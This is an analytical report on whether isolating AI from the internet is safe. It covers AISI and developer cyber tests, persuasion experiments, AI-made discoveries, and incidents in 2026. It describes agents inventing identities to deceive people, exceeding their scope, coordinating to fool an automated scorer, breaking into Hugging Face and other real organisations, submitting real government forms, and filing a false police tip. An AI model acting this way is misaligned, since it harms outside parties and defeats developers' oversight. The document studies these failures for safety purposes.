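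AISI offers several explanations. The exercise was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't succeed without going beyond the intended task. But agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks that the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't explain how the agents could use the open internet. AISI also hadn't told the agents not to deceive people, because it assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't need that instruction. Clearer instructions might have prevented some of the 19 actions, but few developers would want to put an agent online if it had to be told not to invent people and lie to a stranger.

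AISI compared two versions of its exercise, both with live internet access, so there was no offline group. An offline agent couldn't have written to a real maintainer. It might have given up, solved the exercise properly, or looked for an equally improper shortcut inside the simulated network, but the July runs can't show which. As Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* points out, the agents that caused trouble never broke out of their sandboxes and used the access AISI had given them.

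A week before AISI discovered the incident, it reported that every model in its cyber evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time. It defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action to complete the task. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) puts the figure for Sol at 12.6% of tests. Models can cheat in this way entirely inside a test environment, so the tendency evidently doesn't depend on an internet connection, though the connection determines who else the cheating can affect.

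These figures don't show how often agents do such things in normal use, because customers get models with the classifiers on and few of them set a nearly impossible hacking exercise. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. But the 44 runs without an incident are weak evidence of safety. Even if all five models were alike and the runs were independent, agents that misbehaved in one run in 20 would still have about a one in ten chance of completing 44 runs without an incident.

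### A simulated internet

In a later experiment, AISI let an agent attack a simulated internet. The agent ran on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, which AISI tested before its release in September 2026. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, an Italian news report, describes an isolated environment with no connection to the real internet. AISI had again switched off the classifiers, and it gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task.

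Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (getting malicious code into software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). As in July, the attacks involved invented identities, this time to deceive simulated developers. Some of these identities were used to post comments disputing correct security reviews.

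These percentages count only completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's willingness to attack and its skill. AISI also found that Astra engaged in unauthorised attack activities more often than the other two models, so greater skill probably doesn't fully explain the difference.

AISI then rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet. According to Punto Informatico, it sometimes did so even though its instructions indicated that it had no internet connection, reasoning that the attack was harmless or that nobody had forbidden it.

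Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It got an automated reply saying to use its best judgement, and sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that a human probably hadn't written the reply. A person who read the request and refused might have prevented some of the attacks. The experiment didn't test this, but it is an obvious next test because supervised access depends on the AI asking and a human answering.

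AISI thinks the main weakness of the experiment is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result. It could have behaved better because it suspected a test, or worse because it thought nobody could get hurt. The same doubt applies to the July runs, which involved real people. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the technical report, in which AISI admits it isn't sure how far the model understood that its targets were real. In one of that summer's accidental incidents, a model apparently mistook a real website for part of its exercise.

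More convincing simulations may not solve the problem for long. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the research there. A superhuman AI would presumably be even better at recognising a test, and one that was waiting for more access could pass every simulation.

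The models rank in the opposite order in OpenAI's own tests, which is a reason not to treat the sequence from none to 6.3% to 29.2% as a trend and extend it to a superhuman AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, quotes another OpenAI result, in which Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%.

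Both sets of results may be right. AISI used what it knew of earlier incidents to look for a particular kind of failure, while OpenAI's coding tasks covered far more ordinary work. A model can improve across thousands of everyday tasks and still do worse in the rare situation where a forbidden method looks like the only one that works. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a note to its system card warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability in other settings. If two existing models can swap rank between tests, no one can extrapolate from either test to a system far more capable than both models.

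### What agents can do offline

In July, AISI connected its agents to the internet because they needed to download tools. By December, the strongest models could manage without it. AISI had built a new exercise called Zero Energy, which simulated the network of a fictional research company. The network had strong protections and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes the researchers as saying they ran all the evaluations "with the internet off". GPT-6 Astra took control of the company's research systems in all 11 runs that an infrastructure fault didn't interrupt. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer version, did so in all 12 of its runs, and Sol never succeeded.

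According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Internet access might have made the models faster, but AISI did not test them online.

A faulty router setting made the exercise easier than AISI intended by letting the models reach protected internal services from the start, although they still had no passwords. No security team was watching, one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the network had no real users or cloud services. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

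Even so, the result suggests that disconnecting an agent limits which computers it can reach much more than it limits what it can do to the ones within reach. An isolated AI still runs on a developer's machines, and those machines need some outside links so that people can supervise it. If models that are not superhuman can take over a hardened network without help from the web, a developer can't count on ordinary network security to keep a superhuman one isolated. Physically separate computers would be a stronger barrier than a well-configured firewall, though far less convenient.

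### Influence through text alone

An isolated AI can also affect the world by persuading the people who read its output. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how persuasive current models are using only text. The researchers ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations in which 6,923 people were the targets of persuasion.

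In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. Either an AI or a human tried to persuade them during the discussion, and nobody told them which. The AI persuaders included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini. A control group chatted with an AI about something neutral.

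The best human persuaders could win £1,000. One group was roughly the top tenth of the 1,154 entrants in an online persuasion tournament. Another was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. Later, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and studying what it would have written in their place. A third group was 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations.

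| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments, and none of the 275 humans had a larger effect than the AI average. Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

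The fourth experiment involved real money. People received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude raised them by about 21 pence. Because only £1 was at stake, this result doesn't show that an AI could persuade someone to give up their savings.

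The AI's advantage came mostly from the amount it wrote. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. People were largely unable to tell which claims were false, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones.

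This suggests that the developer of an isolated AI could make it less persuasive by slowing it down and keeping its answers short. Both are easy to do, and they restrict the AI much less than the low-bandwidth oracle's five-bit answers. But the slowed AI was still as persuasive as debating champions who had trained against it. A superhuman AI might also find better arguments instead of just more of them, and we can't test that with any of these models.

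The participants in these experiments had little at stake, since they were paid volunteers giving a stranger their opinions about public policy. Persuading a guard to break a rule is a different task, and a guard would have colleagues to consult and a reason to be suspicious. The experiments therefore show that an AI can considerably influence opinions and small donations through text alone, but they don't measure how easily it could persuade someone to let it out of isolation.

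An AI with internet access might be a little more persuasive in each conversation, because it could look people up and tailor its arguments to them. The evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites one study in which messages matched to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and a later one by Hackenburg and others in which personalisation had only small effects.

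An internet connection would add far more by increasing the number of conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues note that, for mass persuasion, how many people a message reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is. They also note that an AI may not reach everyone it tries to, since websites and messaging services check who their users are. People outside a paid survey may also not give a chatbot 14 minutes.

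Most of the effect also wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither Claude nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision about donating. To keep its influence, an AI might have to talk to the same people repeatedly. A connected AI could try this with millions of people at once, while an isolated one could try it only with its own staff. But those staff would be talking to it every working day, and nobody has yet tested what months of such conversations would do.

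## Reported discoveries in science and medicine made with AI

By the autumn of 2026, AI developers were announcing new results in mathematics and biology almost every month. The developers describe at length what the AI did but seldom mention what its internet access contributed. That contribution probably depends on the kind of work, because mathematicians need little from the outside world, while drug developers eventually have to test their drugs on patients.

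### Mathematical proofs

On October 6, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. They form 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI says they solve or advance hundreds of open problems. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that nearly every published result came from one agent answering one prompt. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

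People seem to have done little of the work. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results followed one fixed procedure. A result on the Riemann zeta function was an exception, and humans edited that manuscript to make it more readable. OpenAI's staff also helped prepare the manuscripts for ten proofs that the company had published in the summer, according to its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. They helped translate those proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

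Checking the October manuscripts will take much longer than producing them did. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them, after a sign error was found in one that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

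OpenAI consulted an outside group of mathematicians before the release. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says this group confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* says the group hasn't endorsed them.

A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for moving fluids, with a Lean version attached. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge showed that the Lean code doesn't match the paper's argument. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, so the theorem is probably true. But anyone who reads the paper to learn the method may be studying an argument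 that no computer has checked. In late October, OpenAI claimed another famous result, about the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it.

None of this work obviously requires the internet. An isolated AI could write proofs, check them with Lean and look up known theorems in an offline copy of the literature. But OpenAI hasn't published its prompts, so outsiders can't easily tell what it let the model look up. Sutherland says the claim that one agent solved these problems from one prompt should be treated as unverified until people can repeat it with the model.

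### An enzyme system in a database

On September 23, Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. The system, which Anthropic named ART, consists of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA (a reverse transcriptase), a neighbouring gene of unknown function, and a row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats attracted much attention because biologists first noticed CRISPR from a similar row.

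*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Anthropic's scientists gave Claude Mythos 5 a single instruction, to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Its agents then worked for 21.5 hours without human input, reviewed one another's work, and filed 19 reports. One agent noticed repeats while reading raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme. It counted them, compared them with known systems, and searched the literature before filing its report.

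Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits its scientists with "only high-level direction", but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that they also did all the laboratory work. They found that the repeats give rise to a set of distinct short RNAs. They had not shown that the enzyme is active or what the system is for, and no outside reviewers had checked their preprint. On the day of the announcement, Amodei told the UN Security Council that ART "may constitute a new gene editing mechanism". He called the finding preliminary, but his claim still went far beyond the experiments.

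It is also unclear how new the discovery was. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had identified the reverse transcriptase. Anthropic claimed only that Claude seemed to be the first to recognise the repeats and the extra protein.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, also disputes that. He says he found these enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified their RNAs more than a year before Anthropic's announcement. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, the group used data from the same 2022 experiment that Anthropic says its AI located by itself. Mestre had not published any of this, but he had uploaded drafts of his thesis and of a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude, and he suspects Claude drew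 on them. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biology team has no access to them.

Outsiders can't check that reply. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's finding matched the Copenhagen team's work, which could mean that Claude had seen the work or that two groups had noticed the same thing in the same data. Either way, people would probably have described ART before long without Anthropic's agents. A Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. The agents may therefore have saved biologists some time, but they didn't find something that humans would have missed for decades.

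An isolated AI could have done most of this search. Anthropic could store the protein database on its own machines, and the agent needed published papers only to check whether anyone had already described the system. The 2022 data might have been missing, because an offline copy of the web may not include the raw data behind a paper. A developer would have to add public archives of genetic sequences to the copy.

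Live browsing wouldn't have found Mestre's manuscript either, because it wasn't on the web. An AI with an email account could have asked the specialists on these enzymes what they were working on, as a careful biologist might. In this case, internet access would have helped with giving credit and avoiding duplicated work, a smaller benefit than a discovery.

### Robin and the scientific literature

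FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, built Robin, an AI system that gets its ideas mainly from published research. In *Robin*, Ghareeb and colleagues (2025) describe how the system looked for a treatment for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. Some of its agents search and summarise scientific papers, and another analyses experimental data.

The AI system Robin proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to clear away waste, and listed existing drugs that might do so. Researchers tested some of the drugs on cells in a dish and gave the measurements to Robin, which suggested a follow-up experiment and more drugs. The most promising was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe as eye drops for glaucoma. The project took about two and a half months.

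People chose the disease and did all the laboratory work. The evidence that ripasudil works came from FutureHouse, which also built Robin. That evidence is from cells in a dish, so doctors would still have to find out whether enough of the drug reaches the back of a patient's eye, and whether clearing the waste slows the loss of sight.

Robin used the internet mainly to read papers, and an offline copy could have served the same purpose. Ripasudil had been on sale for about a decade, so a collection of papers a year out of date would have contained nearly everything Robin needed. Amodei expects many discoveries to come from connecting known facts in this way.

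An AI can also be useful just by finding published results that people have overlooked. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems", from a list of questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had found the solutions in existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the list, had marked the problems as open because he didn't know of a solution.

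OpenAI's researchers withdrew the claim, but finding the papers was still useful. The mathematician Terence Tao said, before the proofs of 2026, that such searches were where AI could help mathematics most immediately. A stored library would work as well as the live web for these searches if it included the obscure papers. Many of those are behind paywalls, which also block an AI browsing the live web.

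### Experiments in other people's laboratories

The connection had a more direct role in a project that OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported in February 2026. They linked GPT-5 to one of Ginkgo's automated labs and asked it to make a standard test protein more cheaply. The production method uses the machinery of cells outside living cells, and its cost depends on the proportions of dozens of ingredients. GPT-5 designed the mixtures, robots made and measured them, and GPT-5 received the results for the next round.

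Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of making the protein fell to about 40% below the previous best. People prepared the ingredients, loaded the machines and supervised them. The two companies made the measurements themselves. They tested only one protein, so the recipe may work less well for others. OpenAI also gave the model a web browser and relevant papers, but nobody ran the project without them, so it is impossible to say how much browsing added to what the model learned from its own experiments.

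The direct link to the laboratory was convenient, but people could have delivered the instructions instead. The 36,000 mixtures arrived in six batches, so a day of review before each batch would have added only six days. Checking every mixture individually would have been impractical, but reviewers could have checked them by batch because all the mixtures used a known set of ingredients to make a harmless protein.

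Anthropic came close to this arrangement when it had Claude design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. People did little beyond writing the first prompt. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that more than 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, with success rates from 90% for the easiest target to zero for the hardest.

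Anthropic says that a success rate of 10 to 15% is typical in the field, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. That comparison is rough, because success depends heavily on the target and Anthropic chose mostly targets that researchers had already studied extensively. The outside testing makes this result more reliable than one a company measured in its own laboratory, but the result doesn't show that any of the proteins would be safe or useful as a drug.

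A protein design is a short string of letters, so an isolated AI could have printed its designs for someone to send. The Next Web notes that the physical tests take weeks, however fast the software is. Adaptyv Bio would like AI systems to send thousands of designs directly to automated laboratories and learn from the results, without a person in between. The company sells laboratory tests, so it has a financial interest in this, but the idea would make sense if better machines cut each round of testing from weeks to an afternoon.

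### From a molecule to a treatment

Rentosertib has probably gone further in development than any other drug for which AI chose both the biological target and the molecule. Insilico Medicine developed it for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. *A Generative AI-Discovered TNIK Inhibitor for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a phase 2a trial, an early test of whether a drug is safe and shows signs of working. The 12-week trial enrolled 71 patients in China, and neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting the drug.

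The trial mainly tested safety, and about as many patients had side effects on the drug as on the placebo. It also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. That amount rose by an average of 98 millilitres among the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 among the 17 on the placebo. The difference is encouraging, because patients with this disease normally get worse. But with so few patients, the difference of 118 millilitres has a margin of error of about 130 either way. A larger and longer trial is needed to show whether the drug works.

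Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, is further along in testing, though it counts as AI-designed only under a looser definition. Nimbus Therapeutics found it with software from Schrödinger that combines simulations of molecular physics with machine learning. In December 2025 Takeda, which now owns the drug, reported success in two phase 3 trials, the large tests that regulators normally require before approving a drug. The trials included about 1,800 patients. After 16 weeks, more than half of those taking zasocitinib had improved by at least 90% on a standard score of psoriasis severity.

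Insilico says it took about 18 months to go from choosing a target to a candidate drug. Human testing began in late 2021, and the phase 2a results came out in June 2025. The small trials took more than twice as long as the part that AI sped up, and the large ones were still to come. Internet access can't shorten the 12 weeks of treatment. Kelly's complaint about thinkism fits this stage better than the earlier ones, since nobody can learn from papers whether a new molecule will help a person's lungs.

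Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, said in October 2025 that AI can't speed up clinical trials, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. Anthropic was then launching a version of Claude for biologists. In a demonstration, Claude pulled the results of a drug study from an online laboratory notebook, compared two dosing plans, and wrote a report for regulators. Anthropic said this took minutes instead of several days, but saving a few days makes little difference to a process that takes years. Claude also needed access to only one database of the company's own records, which a developer could provide without giving it access to the rest of the internet.

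Internet access might still shorten the time before a trial starts. The doctor treating the rare-disease patient would struggle to find 71 volunteers, but an AI that could write to hospitals in 40 countries might find them in weeks. For rare diseases, this may be one of the most valuable uses of an online AI, but none of the reported cases tested it.

### Successes without a comparison group

All of these results were made public because someone was pleased with them. When OpenAI published its ten proofs in the summer, Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't reported how many other problems it had spent the same money on without success. For the October manuscripts, OpenAI did give a total of 4,000 problems. The model produced something worth publishing on about 9% of them, if each group of results counts as one problem. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the unsolved problems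 too, because a list of failures would show other mathematicians what the model can't do.

A fixed set of problems prevents this kind of selection. In early 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online, in a challenge called First Proof. In the organisers' own tests, AI systems confidently offered proofs of all ten, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. If a company had run the same tests and announced only the two correct proofs, the public would not have known about the eight failures. The models were much weaker than those of late 2026, so the score is out of date.

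None of the cases has a comparison group. Nobody gave the same research task to an identical AI without internet access, or gave human experts the same money and time. If nearly all research agents are online, nearly all their discoveries will come from online agents, even if internet access contributes nothing.

The cases may also underestimate how much an internet connection could help a superhuman AI. Developers give today's systems work that suits them, mostly searching data, writing proofs and designing molecules, all of which are easy to do offline. Few people would let a current model recruit patients or negotiate with a factory, so no discoveries have depended on an AI doing either. A superhuman AI might be very good at such work, in which case isolating it would sacrifice more than these examples suggest.

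Some of the missing comparisons would be quick to run. The enzyme search took less than a day, so Anthropic could repeat it several times with stored papers and several times with the live web, and have biologists judge the reports without knowing which were which. The new searches would have to use a different family of enzymes, because ART is now in the literature.

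## Unauthorised actions by AI agents on the live internet in 2026

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into the computers of outside organisations, submitted real forms on government websites, and sent the police a false tip about a murder, all without being asked to. In every case below, a developer or one of its partners, not a customer, was training, testing or using the model. Like the discoveries, the incidents have no comparison group, and most public information about them comes from the companies whose models caused them.

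| Incident | Task | Should the AI have been online? | Harm found | Time until the developer knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Hacking exercise | No | Break-ins at outside organisations | About seven months |
| Three other Claude models, from April | Hacking exercises | No | Break-ins at three organisations, with loss of credentials and user data | About three months for the earliest |
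| OpenAI agents, July | Hacking exercises | No | Break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere | Ten days at most |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, July | Example tasks on random web pages | Yes | A false tip, which a spam filter caught | 72 days |

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each task gave an agent a program to break into, one flaw it could use, and a secret code to retrieve as proof. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, later investigated what happened instead.

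Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, trace the attack to tasks that had no solution. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40% of its programs are impossible to break into through the permitted flaw. On July 8, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, and many of those with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found a place on OpenAI's network where they could leave messages for each other. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

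Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had cheated, so they looked for ways to fool it. They hoped that records of other runs, stored at Hugging Face, would show how the scorer worked. On July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed on the internet. By the next afternoon, agents were running their own code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack.

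Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents went to Hugging Face for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues think the scorer mattered more than the answers, because many agents were already confident that their tasks had no answer. Their explanation is more worrying, because an agent that knows how to fool a scorer could do so in any test marked the same way, while stolen answers are useful in only one.

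The agents also organised themselves. One sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Others sought out agents with little budget left and pressed them to run risky experiments for the benefit of the rest. Some of these volunteers crashed their own runs as a result.

OpenAI had chances to notice the behaviour earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that it emerged in the company's research environment in May, more than two months before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI then learned almost by accident that it was responsible. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging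 Face to cancel a set of credentials and was told they had already been cancelled.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on July 21. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the agents had also compromised parts of the company's own research infrastructure and accessed other outside systems. A safety non-profit has since sued OpenAI. A company spokesperson called the incident serious and the lawsuit "completely without merit" (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*).

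OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, included a plan to harden the company's research network. On September 20, less than four weeks later, another OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot, although it should have had only an offline copy of the web. Asking a chatbot a question does much less damage than a break-in, but the agent had crossed the kind of barrier that the plan was meant to strengthen, and it could now get help from an AI that OpenAI didn't control.

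### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The search began on July 23 and had found three break-ins by the next day, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each, Claude's exercise was to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret. Claude had been told that the environment was a simulation without internet access. It was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the test environment.

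In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. Each time, it eventually recognised that the company was real but carried on. Anthropic's July account mentions stolen credentials and access to several hundred database rows. Its September account adds that the model deleted records.

Claude Mythos 5 created the software package that ended up on 15 real systems. To publish it, the model needed an email address, and to get one it needed a phone number. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number before finding an email provider that didn't require one. The third model, an internal research system, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

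Anthropic found the fourth case in August, in records that its first search had missed. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its exercise, found that it couldn't, and then broken into other organisations' systems.

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because Claude kept writing in its reasoning that the internet was simulated. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said.

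Anthropic's researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident, changing the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more often that it might do harm, but it attacked about as often as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When the researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 single pieces of the original evidence without the surrounding context, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been reckless in pursuing its task and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning.

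The internal model kept attacking in most of the researchers' later reruns, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. In July, Anthropic had seen that first result as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better.

### The false homicide tip

On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which collects information about unsolved killings for the Philadelphia police. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description in the area" and asked the police to get in touch. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the model left the name and contact fields empty.

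Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after it was submitted. It also stopped the automated process that produced it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reproduces the police statement, which reports no sign of unauthorised access to police systems but calls the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) includes the tip among cases with "minimal real-world impact". Both judgements seem fair to me. The tip did little harm because the police had a spam filter, not because of anything Anthropic did.

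The same review found other cases, some on US government agencies' websites. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* describes an evaluation in which an unreleased model was supposed to fill out a practice version of a government form. Several times, when the practice version failed to open or the model closed it by accident, the model submitted the real form on the real website. In another test, Mythos 5 had to work out where a photograph was taken. Its tools limited how it could use a local government's property map, so it found a way to take the data directly from the server.

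These cases did much less damage than the break-ins, but they are more informative about everyday use. In September, Anthropic had argued that the behaviour in the four break-ins was unlikely to arise when nobody instructs Claude to conduct a cyberattack. The models still got around restrictions when asked to fill out a form or identify a photograph, which are tasks customers routinely request.

### What the agents were trying to do

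Of the three meanings of "turn against humans", hostility fits the incidents worst. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report on the attack, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious, according to Fortune. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents wanted to tamper with the records of their work, but in the cases they saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never people. Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents of any goal beyond the assigned task. All three findings rely heavily on what the models wrote, which Anthropic had just learned can be misleading.

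Excessive zeal fits better, though not perfectly. OpenAI's agents had permission to use one flaw, and many of them recognised that they couldn't succeed that way. They were pursuing a passing score, which is a stand-in for the skill OpenAI wanted to measure. Omohundro's chess robot makes the same substitution when it raises the number in its register instead of playing chess.

Even the desire for a score doesn't explain why the volunteers wrecked their own tasks to help the others. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained its agents to collaborate in certain situations, so the agents may have applied a useful habit to the wrong group. The volunteers' behaviour also fits poorly with a simple version of the argument about self-preservation, because they gave up their own runs when that served a shared aim. Bostrom could reply that his argument treats self-preservation only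 as a means to an end, but the example suggests that switching off individual copies might do little to discourage a group of them.

The models also showed some indifference to harm. Nothing suggests that they were trying to hurt anyone, but the possibility of hurting someone rarely stopped them. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they thought it would help their peers. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time took part. When Mythos 5 came across signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work whether or not the environment was real.

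The models were far from completely indifferent. Mythos 5 stopped when the evidence was unambiguous, and Opus 4.7 attacked significantly less often when Anthropic's researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. An AI that cared only about calculating the decimals of pi would have ignored the evidence and the clues, unless stopping helped it calculate more decimals.

### Engineering failure or warning shot

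Much of what went wrong came down to ordinary engineering mistakes. Somebody left a connection open in Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic believes none of the four break-ins would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), by the security advisory firm IANS, emphasises the gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance.

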